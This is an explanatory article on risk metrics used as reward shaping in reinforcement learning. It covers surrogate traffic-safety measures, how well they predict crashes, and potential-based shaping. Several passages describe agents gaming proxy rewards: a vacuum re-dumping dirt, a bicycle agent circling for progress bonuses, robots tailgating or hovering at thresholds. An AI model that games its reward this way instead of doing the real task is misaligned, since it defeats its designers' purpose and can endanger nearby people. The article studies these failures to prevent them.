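# Proxy Risk Signals as Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning Safety

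## What reinforcement learning optimises, and why rare harm is hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use it to train robots, vehicles and game players, partly because they only have to score what happens instead of specifying the correct action in every situation.

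The outcomes that matter most for safety, such as a robot crushing someone's foot, should be very rare, and a learner that almost never encounters an outcome learns almost nothing about it. Designers therefore often add a second number alongside the reward, which they compute at every moment from things that are easy to observe, such as the robot's distance from a person or how many seconds remain before the two would collide on their current courses. The formula for this number is called a risk metric. When its output is used in training, that output becomes a risk signal, and it is a proxy because it stands in for harm.

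### The robot and its reward

Suppose a robot carries parts across a factory floor where people also work, like the one that Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) tested in simulation in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*. At each time step the robot is in some *state*, which consists of its position and speed, the positions of nearby workers, and its destination. It takes an *action*, such as braking or turning left, then receives a reward and enters a new state. Training changes the robot's *policy*, the rule that picks an action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt at a delivery, which starts at the depot and ends when the robot reaches the drop-off point or something else stops the attempt.

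Training aims at the total over an episode, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, call the *return*. Usually later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ (gamma), the *discount* factor, lies between 0 and 1. It matters for safety because it determines how much a later harm counts in the current decision. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, a collision ten seconds after a bad turn lies 100 steps ahead. With γ at 0.99, the collision penalty still has about 37% of its full weight when the robot chooses whether to turn. With γ at 0.9, that falls to about 0.003%, so the penalty has almost no effect on the choice.

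The same policy can earn different returns in different episodes by chance, so training optimises the *expected* return, which is the average over all the ways an episode might go. A rare catastrophe affects this average only by its probability multiplied by its penalty.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A draft revision of the International Organization for Standardization's machinery-safety standard (ISO, 2025) defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary entry for *risk* (IEC, 2013) traces that definition of risk to a 1999 guide. Harm can also be defined more broadly to include losses such as a wrecked machine, which the ISO draft does not cover.

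The loaded robot is a hazard whenever it is moving, even if nobody is near it. A worker who steps into its aisle is exposed to that hazard, but is injured only if something goes wrong, such as the robot failing to brake, and the worker doesn't get out of the way. The ISO draft divides the probability of harm into exposure, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Risk also depends on how severe the harm would be.

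Of the factors on this list, the distance to the nearest worker bears only on exposure. It doesn't indicate whether the worker has seen the robot coming, or whether the robot is creeping along empty or moving at walking pace with half a tonne of gearboxes, so two robots one metre from a person can pose very different risks.

### Why collisions alone teach slowly

Why not skip the distance and charge the robot for collisions only? Suppose that its current policy ends one episode in 100,000 in a collision. The chance that 10,000 episodes contain no collision at all is

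(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.905.

If the first collision takes on average 100,000 episodes, about nine in ten training runs of 10,000 episodes would include no collisions. In those runs, the size of the collision penalty makes no difference because nothing triggers it. At five minutes a delivery, 10,000 episodes take about five weeks of driving round the clock, and 100,000 take most of a year. The ISO draft cautions that an empty accident record does not guarantee low risk. Here, for example, a policy twice as dangerous would also complete 10,000 episodes without a collision about 82% of the time.

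A single collision also provides little information. Distinguishing this policy from the one that is twice as dangerous requires counting collisions over about 1.2 million episodes of each. That yields about 12 collisions against 24, a gap only twice its standard error. Simulation helps a lot because it makes episodes easy to run. But training makes many small changes to the policy, and every real improvement makes the next collision rarer.

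Sutton and Barto discuss a related difficulty called sparse reward. If reward comes only on reaching a goal, an untrained agent may wander for a very long time before it earns any. Rare harm poses the same problem with penalties in place of rewards, except that the shortage develops during training. An untrained robot bumps into things constantly, so it has plenty of collisions to learn from. As it improves, it has fewer, and those that remain are the ones worth worrying about.

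Raising the penalty for accidents can deter reckless policies, but the penalty has to be very large. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) worked out how large in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They assume that an ordinary episode returns between −1 and 1, and that an accident, which has probability p, returns −r. Accidents therefore lower the expected return by p times r. For the factory robot, with p at one in 100,000 and a penalty of 100, that is 0.001. A reckless policy that doubles the collision rate loses another 0.001, but it still has a higher expected return if it completes one extra delivery in 500 at a reward of 1 each. To rule out such trade-offs, r has to be far larger than 1/p, which here is 100,000.

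The variance of the return grows roughly as p times r squared, where p is the probability of a collision in an episode and r is the penalty for one. With r at 1,000,000, the average penalty is 10 per episode, which is large enough to influence the policy. Yet across a batch of 10,000 episodes, the observed average will be 0 about nine times in ten and at least 100 the rest of the time, so it will never be close to 10. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that baseline subtraction, a standard way to reduce noise in estimates, only moves the noise into the baseline. Since it takes 1/p episodes on average to see one accident, they treat 1/p as the minimum number of episodes for any algorithm that works from expected reward.

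They handled safety outside the learned component, which picks the manoeuvre. A planner that does not learn then turns the manoeuvre into a path subject to hard constraints. This may well be the better design for a slow robot with a dependable emergency stop, but it still relies on hand-made notions of danger. One of their constraints forbids the car to come close to another vehicle's predicted position, which is a proximity rule used as a limit instead of a reward.

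The floor of 1/p also rests on the assumption that only accidents are informative, which is doubtful. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, divided training data into normal events and rare critical ones. They assumed that normal events contribute nothing, on average, to the gradient (the direction in which training changes the policy), though these events still add noise to its estimate. They proved that using only the critical events keeps the estimate correct on average and reduces its variance to, at most, the original variance multiplied by the critical events' share of the data. If one event in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

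That factor depends on the further assumption that the squared size of the individual gradients is unrelated to whether an event is critical. Liu and Feng think this is most likely to hold at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. The larger problem is that someone has to identify the critical events. Liu and Feng argue that crashes alone are not enough because the learner also needs near misses, in which the vehicle avoided a crash, to compare successes with failures. Near misses cause no injuries to count, so someone has to define what qualifies as one, and a risk metric is used to do this.

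### Measuring harm and guiding learning

Suppose the designer subtracts a little reward for every step the robot spends within two metres of a worker. The word "reward" can now mean several things. The *true reward* would score outcomes as the designer and the people affected want them scored, which here means that parts are delivered and nobody is hurt. Usually nobody has written it down in full. The *proxy reward* is the one the program trains on. The penalty for closeness is a *shaping reward*, added to guide learning rather than because standing near someone is bad in itself. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe the reward a learner receives under shaping as the sum of true reward and shaping reward, but acknowledge that the boundary between them blurs when the true objective is not given.

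If the penalties for closeness outweigh the reward for deliveries, the robot's best policy is to stay in the depot all day. This is a mild case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward or defeats the designer's purpose (formal definitions vary). In worse cases, the proxy improves while people get hurt more often.

A risk number can measure harm, guide learning, or both, and it is easy to assume it does both when it does only one. It measures harm if higher numbers go with more frequent or more serious injuries, so that a policy with a lower total is safer. It guides learning if its changes from moment to moment steer the robot towards safe behaviour.

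A complete injury log is about as good a measure of past harm as one can get, but it is hopeless as a guide for the reasons just given. The closeness charge might be an excellent guide, bringing collisions down from one episode in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and still rank the resulting policies wrongly. For example, one trained robot might move slowly through a crowded aisle and incur a large charge, while another takes an empty back route at full speed, past a blind corner, and incurs almost none. The charge would rank the second robot as safer, even though it could hit a worker stepping out from the corner.

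The signal's two jobs, guiding training and measuring risk, also require different evidence. To test whether it guides well, researchers can train one policy with it and one without it, then count the collisions under each. To test whether it measures well, they can check whether situations with higher values lead to more or worse injuries. That check has to cover the situations the trained robot gets into, because a formula that was accurate for last year's cautious robot may never have been tested at the blind corner.

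Some designers train an agent to raise the risk signal instead of keeping it low. Huck and colleagues rewarded a virtual worker in simulation for getting into danger from the robot, which exposed flaws in the robot's controller. They called their metric a simplified heuristic and kept it separate from the yes-or-no specification of what counted as unsafe.

Errors in the formula do different damage in these two settings. Training a robot to minimise the number pushes it towards places where the number understates the danger, such as the blind corner. A tester trained to maximise the number instead learns to seek places where the danger is overstated, perhaps right beside a robot that has already stopped. A bad formula can cause a delivery robot to injure someone or take many pointless detours. In a tester, it leads to false reassurance, because the failures the tester never provoked are still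 in the machine. A formula that has worked well in one setting may therefore still be unreliable in the other.

### The textbook advice, and why designers depart from it

The standard textbooks advise against this. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook, Russell and Norvig imagine a robot vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it picks up. It can maximise its score by repeatedly cleaning up dirt and dumping it back on the floor. It would be better to reward the robot for having a clean floor. Their general rule is to score the result one wants in the environment, not how one thinks the agent should behave. Sutton and Barto similarly write that the reward should convey to the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved." In their example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them while losing the game.

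For the factory robot, this would mean rewarding deliveries, penalising injuries, and leaving distance out of the reward. Sutton and Barto suggest putting the designer's knowledge in the initial value function instead. A value function is the learner's running estimate of the return to expect from each state, and the designer could start it with low values near workers. This has the advantage of leaving the reward unchanged. When harm is rare, however, the resulting caution does not last long, because experience revises the initial values. After 10,000 episodes without a collision, the estimates for places near workers will tend to drift up towards those for anywhere else.

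Designers do use reward shaping in practice. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 of them included shaping rewards, with another two arguable. Some publications rewarded the car for increasing its distance from other vehicles, or for keeping out of the oncoming lane. Knox and colleagues attributed the temptation to shape partly to delayed feedback. Much of a drive's value is determined only at its end, so it is hard to work out which decisions along the way deserve the credit. They criticised one publication's penalty for changing lanes because it would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. They also warned that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and that a designer may notice only the faster learning.

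The best defence of shaping comes from Sutton and Barto themselves. They argue that an agent with limited time, computing power and information can sometimes get closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. In their example, an animal cannot observe its own evolutionary fitness and mostly cannot assess nutrition directly, so evolution equipped it to seek certain tastes. A delivery robot, similarly, cannot observe its own probability of hurting someone, but it can observe distance. Sutton and Barto caution that a taste can become harmful in surroundings that differ from those in which it evolved.

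## Choosing a quantity to stand for danger

A designer who adds a risk signal has to choose a quantity for the robot to compute. Most ready-made formulas come from traffic engineering, where researchers use these "surrogate safety measures" to study near misses. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) lists dozens in its index of acronyms, from Time To Brake to Steer Threat Number. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed 56 sources in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and concluded that no single measure is valid everywhere. Each measure rests on an assumption about how people and machines will move, so the designer has to find one whose assumption mostly holds where the robot works.

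### Collisions and distances

The simplest risk metric is a collision indicator, which is 1 when the robot hits something and 0 otherwise. It requires no assumptions about motion and gives no false alarms. Apart from slow learning, its main fault is that it treats all collisions alike. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite a dozen publications on automated driving that give every collision the same fixed penalty. They point out that a minor bump at low speed is then penalized as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. A car trained this way has no incentive to brake once a collision is unavoidable, or to scrape a wall instead of hitting a person.

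One alternative in the review sets the penalty at x(v² + 0.5), where v is the vehicle's own speed at impact. The penalty is 1.5x for a bump at 1 m/s and 225.5x for a crash at 15 m/s, about 150 times as much. But hitting a wall still carries the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at the same speed, and a stationary car that another vehicle rams at speed receives only 0.5x. Some publications set separate penalties for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed obstacles. Others base the penalty on the damage done, which Abouelazm and colleagues consider feasible in simulation but extremely difficult in real traffic.

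Distance gives the learner something to work with at every step. A common form is

danger = e^(−d/k),

where d is the distance to the nearest person or vehicle and k is a length the designer picks. The value is 1 at contact, 0.37 at distance k, and under 0.01 at five times k. (Testing agents sometimes earn inverse distance as a reward.) The formula assumes that being near is dangerous whatever the speed and direction, so a robot driving away from a worker scores the same as one driving towards them.

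### Time to collision

Time to collision takes motion into account:

TTC = gap / closing speed, if the gap is shrinking; otherwise infinite.

Time to collision dates from 1972 and is still the most widely used of these measures. The conventional formula assumes that both vehicles keep their current speed and heading (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025, *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*). Abouelazm and colleagues consider time to collision a better basis for reward than distance, because a small gap is often harmless, whereas a short time to collision requires an immediate response.

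Three situations in which one car follows another in the same lane show how much the choice of quantity matters. The distance metric uses k = 10 m, and the impact energies are for cars of equal mass with no braking.

| Situation | Gap | Closing speed | Distance metric | Time to collision | Required deceleration | Impact energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow approach | 10 m | 5 m/s | 0.37 | 2 s | 1.25 m/s² | 1 unit |
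| Fast approach | 60 m | 30 m/s | 0.002 | 2 s | 7.5 m/s² | 36 units |
| Matched speeds | 2 m | 0 m/s | 0.82 | infinite | 0 m/s² | no impact |

The distance metric ranks the matched pair as the most dangerous and rates the fast approach as hardly dangerous. Time to collision rates the two approaches as equally dangerous, although the fast one would release 36 times as much energy, and it rates the matched pair as safe. Only required deceleration, explained below, ranks the fast approach as the most dangerous.

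The matched pair is a common case. In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, Laughter (2026) analysed 745,540 video frames of one car following another on an expressway in Nanjing. In 51.2% of them, the follower was no faster than its leader, so time to collision was infinite and required deceleration was zero. Laughter calculated that in 7.6% of these apparently safe frames, the cars would have collided if the leader had suddenly braked at 6 m/s² and the follower had braked equally hard after a one-second reaction time. Under the same conditions, the 2 m gap in the example above would close in about 0.8 seconds, before the follower began to brake, and the cars would collide at a relative speed of nearly 5 m/s.

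These collisions are hypothetical, since the recordings contain no crashes to check them against, and the 7.6% depends on the assumed braking and reaction time. Still, a car 2 m behind another at motorway speed is plainly in danger. Time headway, the gap divided by the follower's speed, is a simpler metric that detects this. At 20 m/s, the headway is 0.1 seconds. According to *Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras*, short headways indicate potential danger even where time to collision is undefined. However, headway does not measure whether the gap is closing.

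Conventional time to collision accounts only for motion along the lane, so it misses sideswipes. Behera and colleagues simulated 30 manoeuvres in which an articulated lorry cut in front of a car. An existing two-dimensional version of the metric identified 7 of the 15 sideswipes, and their own version, which tracks the headings of tractor and trailer separately, identified 14. They tested it only in simulation. A factory robot towing a cart round corners poses the same geometrical problem.

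### Braking, crossing paths and worst cases

Required deceleration, often called DRAC for "deceleration rate to avoid a crash", measures how hard the follower must brake:

DRAC = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap).

The calculation of required deceleration assumes that the vehicle ahead holds its speed and that the follower brakes at once. If the follower takes one second to react, both approaches in the table lose half their gap before braking begins, and the required deceleration doubles. The slow approach then needs 2.5 m/s², which is ordinary braking, but the fast one needs 15 m/s², which ordinary cars cannot achieve. Kuang, Qu and colleagues (2015), in *How Does the Driver's Perception Reaction Time Affect the Performances*, added reaction time to three widely used metrics and found that they represented rear-end risk better, though on only one stretch of Australian motorway.

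Some papers misprint this formula, so anyone copying it should check it first. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) omits the factor of 2, which doubles every value. *Enhancing Mixed Traffic Flow with Platoon Control and Lane Management* divides the difference between the squared speeds by the gap, instead of dividing the square of the speed difference by twice the gap. For a car doing 30 m/s that is 10 m behind one doing 25 m/s, the standard formula gives 1.25 m/s². The other two give 2.5 and, ignoring the sign, 27.5 m/s². A designer who takes the formula from one paper and the danger threshold from another could end up with a robot that treats ordinary traffic as dangerous.

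Because drivers can steer as well as brake, *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) defines risk as the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent the collision. This definition handles crossing and merging paths better, but it too leaves out how bad the collision would be.

Post-encroachment time, or PET, is designed for crossing paths:

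PET = time the second road user enters the shared area − time the first one leaves it.

If the robot clears a crossing and a worker steps into the same spot 0.8 seconds later, the PET is 0.8 seconds. Calculating it requires no assumption about motion because it is measured from what happened. But as Salah and colleagues stress, it isn't known until the encounter is over, so it can't be used to warn of that encounter. In training, it can only be used to reward or punish the robot afterwards. A worse flaw for a reward is that PET can make a near-collision look like a very relaxed encounter. If the robot brakes violently, stops a few centimetres from a crossing worker, and then waits five seconds before moving on, the PET is over five seconds.

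Responsibility-sensitive safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, plans for a bad case instead of extrapolating the present one. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The follower accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes only at a rate it can guarantee. The safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B),

or zero if that comes out negative. Here v and u are the speeds of the follower and leader, ρ is the reaction time, a is the follower's greatest acceleration during it, b is the follower's guaranteed braking and B is the leader's hardest braking. Take two cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The safe gap is 56.5 m, so the pair 2 m apart fails badly. If the follower can also guarantee 8 m/s², the safe gap falls to about 26 m. The result is therefore only as good as the designer's figures for braking.

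The model also covers less than its name suggests. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, an early attempt to combine such rules with a learned highway policy, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) promised that the car would not be *responsible* for any accident. The car could still injure a pedestrian who steps out where they shouldn't.

Risk fields spread danger over a map. Each obstacle, person or road edge contributes a hump, and the total at any point is a weighted sum, for instance

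risk = w₁e^(−d₁/k₁) + w₂e^(−d₂/k₂) + …

Designers can make the humps in a risk field taller for heavy vehicles or stretch them ahead of fast ones. A field gives a graded reading even where time to collision is infinite. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* cites reports that fields correlate with how much risk people say they feel, but notes that fields don't convert neatly to standard traffic measures. Makantasis and colleagues warn that planners that simply move downhill on such a field may choose a path that the vehicle cannot physically follow. The weights are the hardest part to defend. Because the field adds up the contributions from all hazards, ten workers behind a solid barrier can outweigh one worker in the robot's path unless the designer models the barrier.

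### What a threshold adds and hides

Most users of these metrics eventually set a threshold. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* starts from typical values in the literature: a headway of 1 second, a time to collision of 1.5 seconds and a required deceleration of 3.3 m/s². In a reward, the threshold prevents penalties during ordinary driving. Abouelazm and colleagues give the usual form, in which the agent receives a penalty only when time to collision falls below the threshold. Without a threshold, a delivery robot would be penalized for every worker in the building, including those it was in no danger of hitting.

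If the penalty is constant below a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a robot receives the same penalty for a time to collision (TTC) of 1.4 seconds as for one of 0.2, and no penalty for staying at 1.6 seconds all day. A penalty of 1/TTC below the threshold distinguishes 1.4 seconds from 0.2, but it still jumps from 0 to 0.67 at the threshold. The robot therefore has a strong incentive to keep its TTC just above 1.5 seconds and no incentive to increase it further.

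A threshold also doesn't show how long the danger lasted. *Ozone* (2026), a platform for transport data, provides two measures meant to fix this. The first adds up the time spent below the threshold, and the second adds up how far the value was below it at each moment. Suppose the threshold is a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. One second spent at 0.5 and ten seconds spent at 1.4 get the same score on the second measure, but the longer episode scores ten times worse on the first. Most people would surely call the shorter episode the near miss.

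People don't brake by thresholds either. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* compared the three typical threshold values with how nine people braked in a motion simulator as the vehicle ahead slowed at various rates. Some of their braking did not coincide with any threshold crossing. Nine people in six scenarios is too few to set better values, and braking shows only when someone felt unsafe, which may differ from when they were in danger. Still, the result suggests that a robot tuned to the standard values may alarm the people around it.

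A more serious problem arises when a threshold becomes the definition of danger. *hia-gat* (2026), which predicts freeway conflicts, takes its risk labels from time to collision and a similar measure for sideswipes, without using crash records. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) runs generated driving scenarios in simulation and labels the outcomes using rules based on such metrics, with "unsafe" as one category. This makes it easy to produce many labels. But a model that predicts them perfectly has learned to reproduce a formula, including the dangers it misses, so the model's accuracy is not evidence that it can predict injuries.

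### How well the metrics predict real crashes

The best recent direct test is in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026). They used 180 recorded sequences that ended in a crash or near-crash and 129 uneventful ones, all from the 100-Car study, which followed 100 instrumented vehicles for a year. They computed three hand-designed metrics throughout each sequence: a two-dimensional time to collision, the predicted margin by which two vehicles would miss each other, and the deceleration needed to avoid a collision. They then loosened each metric's alarm threshold until it caught at least 90% of the dangerous sequences, and counted the false alarms.

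On average over that range, the metrics raised false alarms in 16% to 20% of the safe sequences. On crashes from SHRP2, a much larger American driving study, the figure rose to between 48% and 56%. When the alarm threshold was set so that at least 90% of alarms were correct, the average advance warning also fell, from around 3 seconds or more to between 0.75 and 2.1 seconds. The performance of risk scores learned from data worsened less.

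Even the poor result beats chance, since a random score would raise false alarms in about 95% of safe sequences at these settings. The good result probably overstates the metric's accuracy, because the researchers kept only safe sequences without braking above 1.5 m/s² for the 100-Car test. That excludes the harder cases, where someone brakes sharply but stays safe. The tests also differ because the SHRP2 set contained crashes but no near-crashes. The drop shows that a metric's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, let alone on the driving of a newly trained robot. Because the tests differ, it doesn't show that the formulas fail for American drivers.

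A larger study, *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), by Li, Shahane and colleagues, mostly from Google Research, compared the rate of hard braking on road segments with ten years of police-reported crashes. It covered about 100,000 segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. Hard braking was recorded on 18 times as many segments as had reported crashes. After allowing for road type, ramps and number of lanes, segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states. The regression coefficients on the logarithm of the braking rate were 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, a segment with twice the rate of hard braking had about 17% more crashes per mile in Virginia and about 1.4% more in California.

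The California effect is tiny, and it reaches statistical significance because there are so many road segments. The braking data also came from recent months and the crash data from earlier years, so the correlation can reflect only lasting features of the road, such as a badly designed junction. That may be enough for choosing which junction to rebuild first.

Turning this finding into a reward would be a mistake. Hard braking marks dangerous places because drivers brake hard there to avoid crashes. A robot penalised for hard braking may learn to brake gently even when that means hitting someone. Abouelazm and colleagues found two driving rewards that penalise hard braking to improve comfort, and warned that this could conflict with safety.

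*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) concludes that this family of metrics is reliable for ranking relative severity but not for estimating absolute risk. Many encounters with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers don't agree on where danger begins, except at very low values. This limitation matters more for reward design than for ranking, because an agent weighs the risk signal against deliveries. The signal therefore has to measure *how much* worse one situation is than another, which none of these metrics does. Even the rankings were not consistently reliable in the SHRP2 test.

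### What researchers have counted as risk

Researchers outside traffic agree less about what to measure. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviews 72 papers that treated risk seriously and tested a method, selected from 418 published between 2017 and 2022 and found in six digital libraries. The review found no general definition of risk or of its types. Researchers had represented risk as loss, variance in the reward, error states to avoid, and costs to keep below a limit.

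Their own proposal centres on the *risk factor*, a group of bad outcomes that someone outside the agent has selected. An outcome qualifies if the same action in the same state could have turned out better, as when a walking robot slips at random, or if the agent doesn't yet know enough about a harmful action to avoid it, as when it first walks into a hole. Their examples also include losing profit on a stock and a self-driving car crashing, either intentionally or because of imprecise controls.

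Most of these are harms to the agent or its owner. Only the car crashes obviously threaten anyone else, which should concern a designer who wants to use a method from this literature to protect factory workers. Variance is a particularly bad substitute for harm to others, because a robot that runs over someone's foot on every delivery can have a perfectly steady return. Two papers that both report "lower risk" may have measured unrelated things. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues ask researchers to describe risk in more detail, including who is harmed, how severely and how often.

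### Questions to settle before adopting a metric

A danger metric depends on the motion it assumes. Islam and Das (2026) explain in *HERMES*, a study of conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, that time to collision can raise false alarms when someone is already taking evasive action and miss hazards that current speeds don't yet reveal. They cite work in which the metric performed worse beyond a horizon of about two seconds. A factory worker can turn round in one step, so a long forecast that assumes constant walking is of little use. The designer should list how people move on the factory floor, including stepping backwards out of a doorway, and compute the metric for each case.

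Salah and colleagues point out that time to collision and post-encroachment time don't reflect how many people are exposed, how severe a collision would be or how long the danger has lasted. They recommend keeping exposure, imminence, potential severity and persistence as separate numbers. This works well for a control room, but most reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so someone still has to decide how to weight them. Both measures also leave out harms that involve no collision with the robot, such as a gearbox falling off it or a forklift swerving to avoid it and hitting someone else.

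A danger signal can't guide the agent where it stops changing. An exponential of distance is nearly flat far away, so it gives no early guidance. Time to collision (TTC) is infinite for half of ordinary car-following. Its inverse, 1/TTC, grows so large near contact that a single frame can outweigh the rest of the episode. The usual fix is a cap, but above the cap the agent has no reason to prefer a glancing blow to a direct hit. Required deceleration keeps rising past what the brakes can deliver, when the more useful quantity is how fast the robot will be moving when it hits something.

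An agent could improve the number without reducing the danger. It could tailgate at exactly matched speed, which makes time to collision infinite, or stay just outside a threshold. According to Salah and colleagues, tracking systems tend to lose people or mistake one for another in the places where paths conflict, so a robot penalized only for the workers it detects may learn to favor those places. The distances will also look fine if workers have learned to jump aside when the robot comes. The designer can check for this by rerunning the same trips in simulation with workers who keep walking.

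## Adding the risk signal without changing which behaviour is best

Penalizing the robot for every step it spends near a worker can make staying in the depot its best policy. The designer can avoid this by rewarding decreases in risk and penalizing increases, instead of penalizing risk itself. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such a reward doesn't change which policies are best, even if the risk metric is poor.

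### Paying for changes in risk

Ng and colleagues give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the true reward, where γ is the discount factor it trains with. To use a risk metric, the designer sets the potential to minus the risk. The robot then pays when risk rises and earns when risk falls.

Suppose the metric is 1 on open floor and 5 right beside a worker. Without discounting, the robot gets a reward of −4 for stepping up to the worker and +4 for stepping back, so the round trip adds nothing. With γ at 0.99, the two rewards are −3.95 and +4.01, and the second counts for slightly less because it comes a step later. The round trip then adds about 0.02, which is no advantage because the robot would get the same 0.02 by standing on open floor for two steps.

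Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 4 for moving away from a worker but forgets to penalise it for moving closer. Each round trip then yields a reward of 4, and a robot that steps up to the worker and back forever collects a discounted total of about 199. Unless deliveries are worth more than that, the robot's best policy is to keep approaching the worker and backing away.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, made this mistake with progress instead of risk. They wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. Balancing needed no shaping, because falls were common enough to learn from. Randløv's Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998), describes an agent that learned to balance solely from being punished for falling, after about 500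 falls on average. But a distant goal is hard to find by chance, so the researchers added a reward for riding towards it. They did not punish riding away. They report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

Half of every lap leads towards the goal. If the bonus were proportional to the ground gained, with no penalty for ground lost, each lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius would bring a bonus for 60 metres of progress, and 17 laps would give as much reward as reaching the goal. Under the potential form, a penalty for the other half of the lap would have cancelled that bonus.

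### Why the payments cancel

Write Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on for the potentials of the states the robot passes through. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel and the total over T steps is γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows. If the task ends, the designer sets the final potential to zero. Either way, the total is −Φ₀, which depends only on where the robot started.

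The expected return of every policy from a given state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This is useful because training rarely finds the best policy. Klassen notes that a policy whose return is within 0.1 of the best with shaping is also within 0.1 of the best without it.

Some risk metrics don't qualify as potentials. Post-encroachment time is not a function of the current state, and a penalty for hard braking depends on the action. The inverse of time to collision must be capped before it qualifies.

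Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any other form of shaping, there is some environment in which it leads to a suboptimal policy, so it can't be guaranteed to preserve the best policy "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such a task). Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that people sometimes misread this as a proof that all useful shaping must be potential-based. A penalty of 0.001 for each step near a worker, with a reward of 10 per delivery, is not potential-based but would hardly change the best route through most factories, though the designer would have to check each one.

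### Endings and changing metrics

The proof requires the potential to be zero when an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the goals keep those potentials when the episode ends, the agent prefers the first goal for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward on the last step, but this doesn't work, because the same imbalance can occur one step earlier.

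The factory robot's episode might end in a collision, with the risk metric at 10. Leaving the final potential at −10 would add a collision penalty of about 10. The designer may want that penalty, but then it belongs explicitly in the true reward, where other people can debate its size.

Grześ applies the same rule to time limits. If training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps, the state where the episode ends needs a potential of zero in that episode, but the same state can keep its usual potential in other episodes.

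Designers also revise their metrics, sometimes during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the potential can change over time without changing which behaviour is best, provided that the penalty or reward for entering and leaving a state uses the state's potential when the agent arrived. Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 5 for entering an aisle with a risk of 5, and an update then raises the aisle's risk to 8. The robot should receive a reward of 5 when it leaves. If it received 8, it would gain 3 just by being in the aisle during the update.

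Software can break this rule unnoticed when an algorithm stores past steps and learns from them again later, as many do. Bahrpeyma points out that the terms of a stored shaping reward no longer cancel if the program uses the new metric to recalculate the potential of the state the learner entered but keeps the recorded potential of the state it left. Recalculating both with the current metric restores the potential form, but the learner then faces a different shaped task after every revision of the metric. The guarantee is also weaker when the potential depends on the learner's internal state, such as its current value estimates, because the guarantee then applies to a larger process that includes the learner and does not carry over to the original task.

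According to Devlin and Kudenko, shaping with a fixed potential preserves the Nash equilibria when several robots learn at once, but it can change which equilibrium they settle into. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no single robot gains by changing its own. If two robots meet at a crossing, "the first yields" and "the second yields" may both be equilibria, and one may be much worse for the people nearby.

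### Shaping as a first guess

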